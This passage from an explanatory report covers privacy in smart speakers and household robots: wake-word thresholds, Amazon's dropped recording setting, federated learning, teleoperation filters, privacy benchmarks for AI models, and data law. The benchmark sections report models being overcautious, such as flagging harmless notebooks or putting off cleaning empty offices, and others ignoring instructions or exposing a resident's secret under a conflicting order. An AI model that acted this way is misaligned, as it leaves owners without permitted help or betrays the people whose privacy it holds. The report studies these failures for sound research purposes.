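Depth sensors may ease this conflict because they measure shape without recording colour or text, such as the words in a letter, though they can still capture the outline of a naked body. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (2026) combines high-resolution depth images with very low-resolution colour images, which lose too much spatial detail to be used alone.

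Thermal sensors measure heat on a coarse grid. *OrganicHAR* (2026), a system that recognises household activities, uses one about ten pixels across, together with radar and lidar. Users willing to accept less privacy for better recognition can add smartwatch motion data or on-device software that estimates body poses.

More detailed sensor data does not always improve recognition. *An Intelligent and Privacy-Preserving Digital Twin Model for Aging-in-Place* (2025) describes software that distinguishes five postures from five-second stretches of thermal data. With six older adults in three houses, it was right 88% of the time at the lower resolution and 84% at the higher one. The lower resolution was therefore better for both privacy and accuracy, but it still may not be accurate enough, since the software would misclassify about 85 of the 720 stretches in an hour. The software had been right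 99% of the time with adults in a mock home, so laboratory results can overstate how well these systems work in real homes.

### The wake-word threshold

A speaker can collect less data by discarding audio until its wake-word detector scores a sound above a threshold. On the old Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, the threshold was usually 0.57 out of 1.

No threshold avoids every error, because a mumbled "Alexa" can score lower than a clear "Alex". Raising it causes more missed requests, and lowering it causes more misactivations. Suppose a household says the wake word 20 times a day, and the speaker also picks up 10,000 other snatches of speech. With invented but plausible error rates, two thresholds might compare like this:

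| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wake words detected | 98% | 90% |
| Other speech accepted by mistake | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Missed requests per day | 0.4 | 2 |
| Misactivations per day | 10 | 1 |

At the lower threshold, the detector wrongly accepts one in a thousand snippets of other speech, yet about a third of its activations are mistakes because other speech is much more common than the wake word. Each day, the higher threshold prevents nine misactivations but misses 1.6 more requests. It is better for anyone who thinks a misactivation is at least 18% as bad as a missed request (1.6 divided by 9).

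People in the same home may disagree about that figure. With a low threshold, the speaker misses fewer requests and the owner repeats herself less often, but a cleaner who never uses the speaker gains nothing. The manufacturer also has a reason to favour the owner, since customers notice missed requests at once and may never notice a misactivation.

A second check for the wake word can reduce misactivations without causing many more missed requests. Amazon runs its check in the cloud, after the first second or two of a mistaken recording has left the home. Running it on the speaker would keep that audio in the home.

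### How much audio a speaker needs to send

Speech software commonly uses audio with 16,000 two-byte samples per second. One microphone channel produces 32,000 bytes per second, or about 2.76 gigabytes per day. Twenty requests of five seconds each take up 3.2 megabytes, so a speaker that sends only requests sends 1/864 of the audio it picks up. Ten misactivations of ten seconds each would double the amount sent.

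Compression shrinks these files, but a speaker that sent audio all day would probably still stand out in a traffic test. One that sent text would not, because 15,000 words of conversation take up only about 90 kilobytes, as much as three seconds of uncompressed audio. At an ordinary speaking rate, the 100 seconds of requests contain about 250 words, which fit into 1.5 kilobytes. That transcript is about 2,000 times smaller than the recording but contains almost everything the owner asked, so the number of bytes a device sends is a poor measure of how much it reveals.

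### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could use a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" to stop the device from sending Amazon the audio of their requests. The device transcribed each request, sent the text to Amazon and deleted the audio, according to TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests*. Amazon still learned what owners had asked, but did not receive their voices or the sounds around them.

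According to an Amazon help page quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, devices with the setting on still sent audio for calls, messages, announcements and voice ID setup. Some features, including live translation, did not work with the setting on.

Reports differ on which devices had the setting. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* lists the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. The help page lists the fourth-generation Echo instead of the Dot. According to that page, several other models, including the Dot, could use the setting if they shared a network with one of the three capable devices, which may explain the discrepancy.

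Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers used the setting. If that figure covers all Alexa customers, it is weak evidence that people did not want the setting, because it worked only in the United States and in English, most Echo models could not process speech themselves, and owners had to find it in a menu.

Amazon's stated reason was that it was adding generative AI features that rely on its cloud. That explains why Alexa+ cannot run on an Echo, but not why it needs the audio. The old setting already sent text to the cloud, and language models can work from text. TechRadar suggests that Alexa+ may use a person's tone of voice to understand a request. WashU's *How Alexa is listening* mentions that Amazon also wants to use customers' commands to train Alexa+.

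Amazon moved the affected owners to "Don't save recordings". Under this setting, the Echo still sends audio to Amazon, which deletes it after processing. Jackson (2025) reported in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that the switch also deleted previously saved recordings and disabled voice ID. Without voice ID, owners lose some personalisation.

Not saving a recording protects the household from anyone who later gets into Amazon's archive. Keeping the recording on the speaker also protects the household from faults and intruders at Amazon during processing, and it means Amazon never receives the voice of a cleaner in the background. Researchers can also verify that a recording was not sent more easily than that it was not saved, because they can measure how much data leaves a speaker but cannot watch Amazon delete a file.

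Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days, so an account with 20 requests a day would contain about 600 of them at any time, compared with about 11,000 if the owner kept everything for 18 months. A shorter limit reduces what a thief with the owner's password could read. But Amazon may keep other records after the owner deletes her transcripts, including the attachments she shared and the products she searched for. Deletion also takes time, and Amazon may keep using the data to personalise Alexa until it is complete.

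### Local assistants and confidential clouds

Some voice assistants can work without a company's servers. Home Assistant, free software that people run on a computer at home, can recognise a spoken command and switch on a light without an internet connection. Users have to set it up and maintain it themselves, and a small home computer cannot run the largest language models.

Apple and Google have tried to combine large models with some of the privacy of local processing. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute, which Google announced in November 2025, use confidential computing. The customer's device encrypts a request so that only a particular kind of isolated server can read it. Before sending anything, the device checks cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. Apple also publishes that software so that outside researchers can look for ways it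 might store or leak a request.

When Amazon ended the Echo setting, it described encryption in transit, which stops someone from reading a recording on its way to Amazon. Amazon's ordinary servers then have to decrypt the recording. Servers in a confidential cloud also decrypt it, but inside hardware that is supposed to keep out even the company's own staff.

| Design | What leaves the home | Whom the household has to trust |
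|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant with local speech recognition | Nothing, for simple commands | Whoever runs the home computer |
| Echo with "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" (ended in 2025) | The text of most requests | Amazon |
| Echo with "Don't save recordings" | The recording | Amazon, including its promise to delete |
| Confidential cloud | An encrypted request | The designers of the hardware and software, and the researchers who check them |

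Apple and Google designed these systems around phones and computers. A confidential cloud for a home robot would have to handle far more data, since a camera may run for hours. It would also protect data only while processing a request. If the software then saves a summary to the owner's account, anyone who can open the account can read it.

### Training on recordings without collecting them

Federated learning trains a model while the recordings stay on customers' devices. The company sends a copy of its model to many devices. Each device trains its copy on local data, then sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. The company averages these changes, adjusts the main model and repeats the process.

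An update can still reveal the data used to compute it. Suppose a tiny model multiplies an input *x* by a weight *w* and adds an offset *b*. Training on one example changes *b* by some amount *g* and *w* by *g* times *x*. Anyone who sees both changes can find *x* by dividing the change in *w* by the change in *b*. If *b* changed by 0.2 and *w* by 0.1, *x* was 0.5. The same division can recover the whole input of some larger networks, one number at a time, if the update comes from a single example. An update based on many examples mixes them, so an attacker has to search for a set of inputs that would have produced it, which is harder but sometimes possible.

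Engineers have two main defences. With secure aggregation, devices mask their updates so that the company can read only the total. With differential privacy, engineers limit the size of each update and add random noise, so that no one household has much effect on the result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, warn that federated learning and differential privacy can make a model perform worse and require a lot of computing.

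Federated learning also makes labelling difficult. If nobody at Amazon can play a recording, nobody there can notice that Alexa mistook Austin for Boston. The device would have to infer the mistake from the owner's behaviour, such as repeating the question. A guest's voice can also still help improve a company's product without the guest's knowledge, so the method doesn't settle whether the training is acceptable.

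### How much a remote operator needs to see

If a person steers the robot remotely, the company can minimize data by showing the operator less. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) first asked 50 people what would concern them about such a robot at home. Before the survey mentioned privacy, 22 raised it, and 18 worried about harm to people or property. These concerns conflict, because an operator who sees too little may break something.

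In a second survey, 47 people compared four filters on images of objects such as a credit card and a pregnancy test. They were most comfortable with "superpixels", a filter that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and fills each group with its average colour. This removes print but keeps the outlines of objects. One version also swapped each hue for its opposite, to disguise familiar brands. About 59% of respondents would let an operator see clearer images under certain conditions, while 19% would do so unconditionally and 16% not at all.

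Butler and colleagues then had 18 people operate a PR2, a research robot with two arms, from behind a barrier. Participants had four minutes to put three objects into a box. Each used a clear view, one with the colour-swapped filter and one that showed only plain boxes where the objects were. Afterwards they took a quiz about the items that had been on the table, such as medicine or political literature.

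Participants placed about as many objects with the filter as with the clear view. On average, they rated the filtered view 0.67 points harder to use but 2.06 points better for privacy. They found the plain boxes difficult at first but performed much better with practice, so an early test may overstate how much a strict filter hinders people.

The researchers also asked participants to use the robot to spy. Some pushed objects around to read their labels or held them up to the camera. Spying doubled participants' quiz scores with the clear view but made no significant difference with the other two. The filtered view also blacked out anything too close to the camera, so holding objects up to it would not have worked.

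The study had 18 participants and one simple task, so it cannot show that the filter would work for other chores. Butler and colleagues note that colour and brightness reveal how clean a surface is, so their filter might hide the stain that a Tau operator is supposed to wipe off. They also did not ask people near the robot whether a filter would put them at ease.

Their filters cover the whole image because households need operators mostly for things that software cannot recognise, and a filter that hides only credit cards has to find the card first. Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues (2015), in *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems*, tested such selective filters on 140 people, who watched videos from a robot in an office. The researchers picked out the objects themselves in video-editing software, so the results show what a filter can do once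 the right object has been found.

The best filter depended on what needed hiding. Blurring worked well for the titles of embarrassing books, but it did not reliably hide the presence of laptops, which the researchers had to black out or replace with the surrounding colours. In a second study, the filters did not make operators worse at their tasks. The results for blurring suggest that the blurring 1X promises for NEO could hide a guest's identity from an operator but not the fact that the owner has a guest.

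### What a robot may repeat

Filters don't stop a robot from telling one resident what another has said. *CONFIDANT* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) presents a privacy controller, software that controls how much of a conversation a robot may repeat. In one scenario, a robot overhears a teenager planning to sneak out to a party, and her father later asks the robot whether it has seen her.

CONFIDANT estimates how private a conversation was from its topic, emotional tone and location, the number of people present and their relationship, and phrases such as "Don't tell anyone this". To derive its rules, the researchers had 174 people judge 58 written scenarios, then sorted the scenarios into low, moderate and high privacy. The software learned from 46 of them and classified 8 of the other 12 correctly (67%). Random guessing among three categories would get about a third right, and always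 answering "moderate" would have been right for 47% of the full set.

Another 95 people watched videos in which someone asked a robot about an earlier conversation. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the robot's respect for privacy at 3.66 with CONFIDANT and 1.70 without it. They rated trust at 2.87 with CONFIDANT, just below the midpoint, and 1.51 without it. The robot without CONFIDANT was easy to outperform because it answered every question in full. A robot that refused to discuss anyone would have been a harder test of whether the software's judgement helps.

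CONFIDANT relied on Google's online services to transcribe and analyse speech, so it would have to send Barbara's phone call to Google to keep her secret from her father. Local software could now do much of this work, but the prototype shows that protecting people from each other is a separate problem from protecting them from companies. Tang and colleagues left out highly sensitive subjects, such as abuse and severe illness, to avoid distressing participants, so they could not test the software on the subjects where a mistake would matter most.

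Different households may want different rules. In *Access Control for Privacy-Conscious Social Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg worked with older adults on a related case, in which a third party asks a robot for private information about its user. An older woman may want her robot to share this information with her nurse but not her son.

### What local processing leaves exposed

A robot that stores all its video at home protects people from contractors who might watch it, but not from the owner or one another. Most of Li's participants wanted separate profiles, but these would not settle who may watch a recording of two people, or give any control to a visitor without a profile.

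Deleting pictures also does not delete what a robot has inferred from them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot infers from a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen that a person has diabetes. The robot could keep that conclusion after deleting the pictures, and it is more useful to an insurer than hours of kitchen video.

Zhang and colleagues propose giving a robot a privacy penalty that depends on such inferences as well as on its actions. The robot would choose the actions that maximise its reward for the task minus λ times this penalty, where λ represents how much a particular user values privacy. It would learn the penalties and λ from feedback, such as a user saying "That's private" or lowering their voice.

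This proposal has not been tested, and the researchers acknowledge serious gaps in it. A parent and a teenager may have different values of λ, and the formula does not determine whose the robot should use. Deleting an inference from a trained model is also much harder than deleting a file. By learning which subjects a resident wants to avoid, the robot creates another sensitive record that other people might like to see.

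Owners have few ways to check what a device does with its data. If a speaker still answers after they disconnect the router, it can work without the cloud. But it may behave differently when the connection returns, as an Echo does when it uploads recordings it made offline. If a speaker uploaded transcripts instead, the sent text from a day of conversation would be small enough to look like a routine software check.

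## Tests of whether AI models respect household privacy

Tang and colleagues' privacy controller only had to decide how much of a conversation to repeat, but a household humanoid has many decisions to make. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical flat tells her robot to clear the kitchen table before the neighbours come to dinner, and her friend has left his epilepsy tablets there. The robot has to look at each object closely enough to identify it, put it somewhere and remember where. If it puts the tablets on an open shelf, the neighbours may see them. If the owner's son asks what they are for, it has to decide what to say.

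Engineers can write some rules, such as keeping the robot out of the bathroom, but they cannot write one for every object and every set of guests. They increasingly leave the remaining decisions to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and can plan a robot's actions. The model has to judge the setting as well as the object. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that the same picture can be harmless in a warehouse and very sensitive in a private home.

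### Why six models tied

In the second half of their study, Sullivan and colleagues gave their 50 household scenes to ten models available in spring 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The models answered the same 15 questions about each scene that people had answered in the survey. Since 27 people had read each scene, the researchers compared each model's answer to a question with 27 human answers.

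Some questions had only two options, such as whether the robot should tell people that it had collected data. On these, six of the ten models always chose the more protective option. People chose it 86.8% of the time, so all six models got the same scores, a micro F1 of 0.868 and a macro F1 of 0.464.

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's choices of an option that match the human answer, and recall is the share of the human choices of that option that the model also made. For every 1,000 human answers, the figures are:

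| | Protective option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Times people chose it | 868 | 132 |
| Times the model chose it | 1,000 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.868 | Undefined |
| Recall | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.929 | 0 |

A program that always chose the protective option, without reading the scenes, would have a precision of 0.868 and a recall of 1 for that option, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.868 × 1 ÷ (0.868 + 1), or 0.929. Its F1 for the other option would be 0. Macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.465 (the study reports 0.464). Micro F1 pools all the answers, and when each question has one answer it equals the share that match, 0.868. On micro F1, the program would have tied with o3, and none of the other four models beat it.

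Always choosing to protect privacy may be a sensible default for a robot in an unfamiliar home, but it does not show that a model is using judgment. On questions with three or more options, the best model, Llama 4 Scout, matched only 53% of the human answers. It could not have matched every answer, because the 27 readers disagreed with one another and the model gave them all the same answer.

The researchers then gave the models information about each respondent. Adding the person's scores on a privacy questionnaire made little difference. Adding how sensitive the person had found the scene made the models less protective, but often in the wrong cases, and agreement on the two-option questions fell by about 17 percentage points. Giving the models one person's full set of answers about another scene raised their macro F1 by about 20 points on the two-option questions and 22 points on the others.

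Part of this gain may come from copying. Grok 3, the best model overall, repeated all of the example's two-option answers in about 90% of scenes. Copying works well if people want much the same from a robot regardless of what it has seen. Scoring a program that copies the example without reading the new scene would show how much the models added, but the study's results do not include this test. The example could also mislead the models. In one case, the person valued privacy highly but was not worried by the scene, and Grok chose more relaxed options than the person wanted.

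### Choosing well and planning badly

Sullivan's scenes described in words what was happening, so the models did not have to work it out from the contents of a room. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, October 2025) reports a harder test of 16 models, counting different reasoning settings separately. The test described rooms in a formal planning language that lists objects and their positions, and added cues such as the sound of continuous speech.

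In one part of the test, the right action depended on the situation. Vacuuming an office, for example, is fine when it is empty but not during a private meeting. The models chose among three actions, one that human raters had judged appropriate, one neutral and one inappropriate. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the appropriate action 59% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When models were wrong, they mostly picked the neutral action rather than the inappropriate one.

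In another part, a model had to infer that something was secret, for instance after seeing someone hide a present, and was then told to move everything off the desk. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, avoided the present every time when it chose from three actions (guessing would avoid it 67% of the time). But it violated the person's privacy in 78% of trials when it had to write its own plan. Violation rates on that task ranged from 71% to 98% across models, although the paper's abstract gives 86% as the maximum.

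Writing a valid plan in this notation was evidently hard in itself. GPT-5's plans completed almost none of the task, even when they left the gift alone, and some models tried to pick up objects that were underneath others. The violation rate therefore mixes this difficulty with poor judgment about privacy, and it does not show that GPT-5 could tell what was right and failed to do it. Still, the comparison shows that a multiple-choice score can greatly overstate how well a model will behave when nobody lists the options for it.

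The models did best in emergencies. When a scene suggested, for example, that a neighbour was being attacked, GPT-5 always chose safety over the neighbour's privacy.

### Failures of sight and failures of judgment

In May 2026, two of the same researchers and two others built a benchmark called ImmersedPrivacy that uses pictures and sound instead of code. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which is set in simulated homes, offices, restaurants and public venues. The paper reports results for 12 models, but only eight are different, because it counts some twice, with and without extended reasoning. The newest include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

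The first of its three tiers tests whether a model can identify a private object, such as a medical record or a social security card, among up to 19 ordinary ones. The model receives pictures of the scene from several angles and lists everything it classifies as sensitive. Accuracy fell as clutter increased, and beyond the simplest scenes, only Google's Gemini 3 models got more than half of their lists right. Five graduate-level volunteers made almost no mistakes on the same pictures.

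A robot could fail this test because it did not see the medical record, or because it saw the record and did not treat it as private. These faults need different repairs. To separate them, the researchers showed four models close-up pictures and asked first for a list of every object, then for the sensitive ones. With 15 objects in the scene, the results were:

| Model | Did not list the private object | Listed it but did not call it sensitive | Got both right |
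|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 12% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 16% | 38% | 46% |

Both Gemini models ran without extended reasoning. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures came from not detecting the object, which a better camera or a second look might fix. Qwen3-Omni-Flash usually detected the object but often did not classify it as private, so sharper images would help much less.

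When models could ask for closer views, most found the private object about 80% of the time, however cluttered the scene. But some also labeled more and more harmless things as sensitive. A robot that did this at home might refuse to tidy a desk because there was a notebook on it.

Closer views also reduce privacy. The last set of pictures came from about 30 centimetres away, where print is generally legible. Huang and colleagues found that people wanted a robot's pictures to be coarsest at this distance. A robot with a 16-by-16-pixel camera could not read a medical record, but it might not recognise one either, and so might carry it into a room full of guests. Engineers who want the robot to use discretion therefore have to let it see more than they would if they only wanted to limit what it sees.

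Text-only tests hide how often models fail to identify private objects in images. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the names of 15 objects in code, it identified the private one 82% of the time, compared with 38% from pictures. With a label such as "social security card", the model doesn't have to recognize the object visually, which is the hardest part of the task.

### When the situation or the order changes

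ImmersedPrivacy's second tier keeps the robot's task the same but changes what people in the room are doing, which the model has to work out from images and background sound. Models were scored on how often they chose the action that people rated highest. Qwen3.5 did best at 65%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. Neither of the top two could process sound, so they received short text descriptions of it instead. Giving the other models the same descriptions improved some scores and lowered others, which suggests that difficulty interpreting audio was not the main problem.

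The models were sometimes too intrusive and sometimes too cautious. When asked to deliver water to a resident, nine out of ten models chose to talk to the resident even if he or she was on the phone. Several of the stronger models knocked before cleaning an empty office or put off the cleaning. As in the earlier benchmark, many of the wrong choices were actions people considered acceptable but not the best.

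The third tier is closest to the kitchen-table problem. The model watches a video in which someone puts an object away and explains why, for example "I don't want the kids to see my pill bottles". Later, another person who doesn't know this tells the robot to take everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model must then select all the appropriate actions from three options, two harmless and one that would expose the secret. Three actions can form seven combinations, so random selection gets exactly the right two 14% of the time.

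Gemini 3.1 Pro got them right 51% of the time, and the best result from any other company's model was 30%. The study gives no score for either GPT model on this tier. Gemini 3 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao selected all three actions in more than half of the cases, in effect carrying out the order as if nobody had mentioned the pills. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were mostly less serious. About 93% of the actions it selected respected the secret, so it seems to have lost most of its marks by omitting permitted actions.

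Extended reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 46% to 51% but lowered Qwen3.5's from 30% to 18%, apparently because Qwen3.5's reasoning focused on the command rather than the earlier wish.

The test doesn't let the model ask first, which a tactful helper might prefer. But asking could reveal the secret, for example if the robot asked the wrong person, "Shall I move the pill bottles too?" A fairer test of discretion would let the model choose whom to ask and how.

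### Privacy against other values

Sullivan's models looked almost too protective, while those in the later tests often gave secrets away. The difference is probably due less to the models than to the drawbacks of protecting privacy in each test. In Sullivan's questions, a model could choose the protective option without any drawback, but in the other tests it had to leave part of a job undone or do it differently.

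Han, Kim and Jo first published *Robot Values*, a benchmark about such trade-offs, in June 2026. They used AI models to write 8,707 household scenes, each with a generated picture and about seven possible actions that serve different values. In one scene, water is on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could reasonably either mop the floor to prevent a fall or comfort her.

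The researchers tested ten mostly small models that developers use for robots. When left to choose, the models favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines, and tended not to choose the actions that put privacy first. Without human choices for the same scenes, it is hard to tell whether the models undervalued privacy or chose as most people would.

The models' response to instructions is more worrying. The researchers told each model to prioritise a particular value and checked whether it picked a matching action. It did so 65% to 80% of the time when the value agreed with what it would have chosen anyway, but only 13% to 25% of the time when the two conflicted, about the same as guessing. Even when a model could correctly say which value an action served, it seldom followed the instruction. These figures cover all the values together, but they suggest that an owner cannot count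 on such a robot to put privacy first when told to.

Training one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on part of the researchers' dataset raised its success rate in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. But the same generator produced the training and test scenes, and the model's score on a separate benchmark of written questions rose only from 48% to 54%. It is unknown whether the training would carry over to real homes.

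### How quickly these scores go out of date

Sullivan and colleagues report that, on a 2023 text benchmark, GPT-4 broke privacy norms in 39% of the cases where people would have withheld information. By October 2025, Gemini and GPT-5 models had completed the same benchmark without leaking a secret, according to Shen and colleagues. The two results may come from different parts of the benchmark, but the improvement was clearly large. Scores on the household tests could rise just as fast, and developers have already replaced every model that produced them.

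No household privacy scores seem to exist yet for models released in the second half of 2026. The nearest evidence concerns physical danger. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a November benchmark of 91 hazardous household scenes, gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised a risk but did not act safely when it controlled the robot. One example is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that the gap Shen and colleagues found between choosing well and acting well can also appear in a much newer model. Privacy tests of current models should therefore have them control a robot as well as answer questions.

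### Who decides the right answer

A higher score on a privacy test shows improvement only if the answers marked correct are right. In *Position*, Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu examined nine studies that used contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to test language models or make them more private. All nine used laws, general directives or people's stated preferences as a stand-in for privacy norms, and none carried out the theory's evaluative stage. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (October 2026) also criticizes researchers for borrowing the theory's vocabulary while neglecting its principles.

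The nine studies did not include the household benchmarks, but the same question applies to them:

| Test | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | 27 American survey respondents per scene |
| Shen and colleagues, changing situations | Five raters with PhD-level education who knew American norms |
| Wang and colleagues, private objects | The researchers, using categories from a 2014 American survey |
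| Wang and colleagues, changing situations | The ratings that Shen and colleagues had collected |
| Wang and colleagues, conflicting orders | The researchers, who wrote each scene to make the wish clear |
| Han and colleagues, instructed values | AI models, which imagined how the people in each scene would react |

The test of private objects fits Nissenbaum's theory worst. It treats a social security card as sensitive wherever it is, even on its holder's own desk, where no one else has received it. In her terms, the test specifies a type of information but not the recipient or the conditions for sharing it. It is still useful for testing whether a model can spot sensitive objects. The test with conflicting orders comes much closer to her theory, because each scene shows whose secret it is, what that person said about it and who should not learn it.

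Five raters is a very small sample for establishing a norm. Shen and colleagues found that their raters disagreed widely on some actions, while the models' ratings clustered. If one model ran the robots in a million homes, it might apply a single view to questions on which the residents disagree.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticize how researchers question models, because a model's answer can change if someone rewords the question or reorders the options. The newer household benchmarks shuffle the options, which addresses part of this problem. But when Wang and colleagues asked models first to rate each action and then to choose one, most models chose their own top-rated action less than half the time. A score that depends so much on the form of the question is a weak guide to how a robot would act when it isn't answering a question.

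Part of the dispute is about labels, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the earlier work is still useful if its claims are narrower. A company that wants to know whether customers will like its robot's behaviour can reasonably compare that behaviour with what people say they want. The objection is stronger where preferences may be unfair. If most raters think an employer may check on a cleaner, a model that reports on her to the employer will score well. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want academics, governments and industry to work out the norms together. That might catch the unfairness, but it would be slow and open to Coggins's objection to experts choosing norms for other people.

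### Learning what one household wants

Zhang and colleagues propose another approach, in which each robot learns from the people it lives with. Besides corrections, it could use instructions ("Never look at the documents on my desk") and behaviour, such as someone shielding an object. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's distinction matters here too, because a robot that learns this way learns one person's preferences. Knowing the owner's preferences is enough to decide whether to read her post to her, but not whether to tell her what the cleaner said on the phone.

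The best evidence that such learning works comes from smart glasses. For *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had ten people wear camera glasses in daily life and then mark what they wanted hidden in their own recordings. People differed over the same objects. For example, three considered the address label on a parcel private, while two were happy to share unopened parcels. The software describes each part of a picture, looks up the wearer's earlier decisions about similar things, and then keeps the part, hides it or asks the wearer.

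Wang and Zhang measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on things to hide and things to keep. Hiding everything, which produced the six-way tie, would score only 50% on this measure. The software scored 57% without any record of the wearer's decisions and 96% with all the earlier decisions. In the main test, where the record built up over time, it scored 92% but missed about one in six of the things that wearers wanted hidden.

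Whether a robot must record private things to learn that they are private depends on how it learns. Instructions require no recording, and neither do examples like those that helped Sullivan's models, each of which was a set of answers about an invented scene. A manufacturer could collect such answers at set-up, before the robot had seen anything. But the people who wore the glasses could not list all their preferences in advance, and added to them as new situations came up. EgoVeil learned those later preferences from recordings of the wearers' lives. Learning from behaviour requires the most sensing, since a robot must be listening to notice that people have lowered their voices.

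EgoVeil's models run locally, so the recordings do not have to go to a company. The record of decisions still has to be stored somewhere, and reducing it to short descriptions may protect it less than expected. When *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* compared two ways of simplifying a robot's map of a home, the more abstract map appeared to reveal more, although it contained fewer measurements.

A robot may also reveal what it has learned about one person to others in the home. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) proposes a digital key for each user, so that a kitchen robot can learn how one person likes a recipe without revealing it to anyone else, even someone with a copy of the trained model. The key does not hide what the robot does in front of people, however, and *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that an observer can infer someone's health or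 habits from how a robot treats them. For example, if the robot tidies every drawer in the flat except one, a guest may suspect that the drawer contains something private.

A robot also learns most from whoever corrects it most. The owner is there every evening and can correct it whenever it annoys her, but the cleaner comes for only a few hours a week and would have to give orders to her employer's machine to teach it her own preferences.

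## What the law covers and where it leaves gaps

The cleaner may be unable to teach her employer's robot her preferences, but she may have legal rights against the company behind it. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data-protection law covers everyone whose data a company handles, with or without an account. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so her rights there depend on a mixture of consumer, wiretap and biometric laws that differ from state to state. Several of the main laws have changed recently or are about to:

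| Law | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version | A legal basis for each use of personal data, and no more data than the purpose needs | Applies since 2018; EU governments are negotiating changes |
| EU radio-equipment rules | Safeguards for personal data in wireless devices | Apply since August 2025 |
| EU Data Act | Access for owners to data their devices generate | Applies since September 2025; design duty covers products launched after 12 September 2026 |
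| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, updates and data minimization | Reporting duties since September 2026; most others from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses, disclosure for others, strict duties for "high-risk" systems | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK product-security law | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, a stated update period | Applies since April 2024 |
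| US children's privacy rule | Parental consent for children under 13 | Deadline for complying with the amended rule passed in April 2026 |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Written notice and consent before collecting a voiceprint or face scan | Applies since 2008; amended in 2024 |

### What the owner can demand

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. Amazon is the controller for recordings that an Echo sends to the cloud. A controller needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent, a contract that requires the data, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Data minimization is also a legal duty, which the product's default settings must meet. A robot vacuum that uploaded photos of obstacles by default would be hard to defend if it could steer without uploading them.

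Data minimization limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose, but the company chooses that purpose. A robot can sweep a floor without storing pictures, while improving its obstacle recognition could require millions of them. Regulators can reject a purpose that is too vague, but minimization does not determine which purposes a household should have to supply data for.

The owner can ask for a copy of her data or have it deleted. The Data Act also lets her obtain the data the robot generates and pass it to another company, such as a repairer. This access could also help her monitor other people, since the robot's logs might show which room the cleaner was in and when. If the data is about someone else, the company may release it only with a legal basis under the GDPR.

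Some security laws would have protected owners of the DJI vacuums better than others. DJI could have met all three British requirements while its servers gave one customer access to 7,000 homes. The broader Cyber Resilience Act requires protection against unauthorised access and covers the cloud services a product needs to work, but these duties begin only in December 2027. Since September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. This rule might not have applied to DJI, because the man who found the flaw meant no harm.

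In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but individuals cannot sue under the same law. In May 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting staff and contractors watch customers' private videos. The FTC said one employee had viewed thousands of recordings from cameras in women's bedrooms and bathrooms, and that weak security had let intruders into about 55,000 customers' accounts. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to delete certain videos, along with any models it had built from them. Amazon denied breaking the law.

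About twenty states have general privacy laws that let an owner request her data or have it deleted. California's is among the strongest, but its rights of access and deletion do not cover "household" data, which belongs to a group of people who share a device.

### Why registered Alexa owners lost in court

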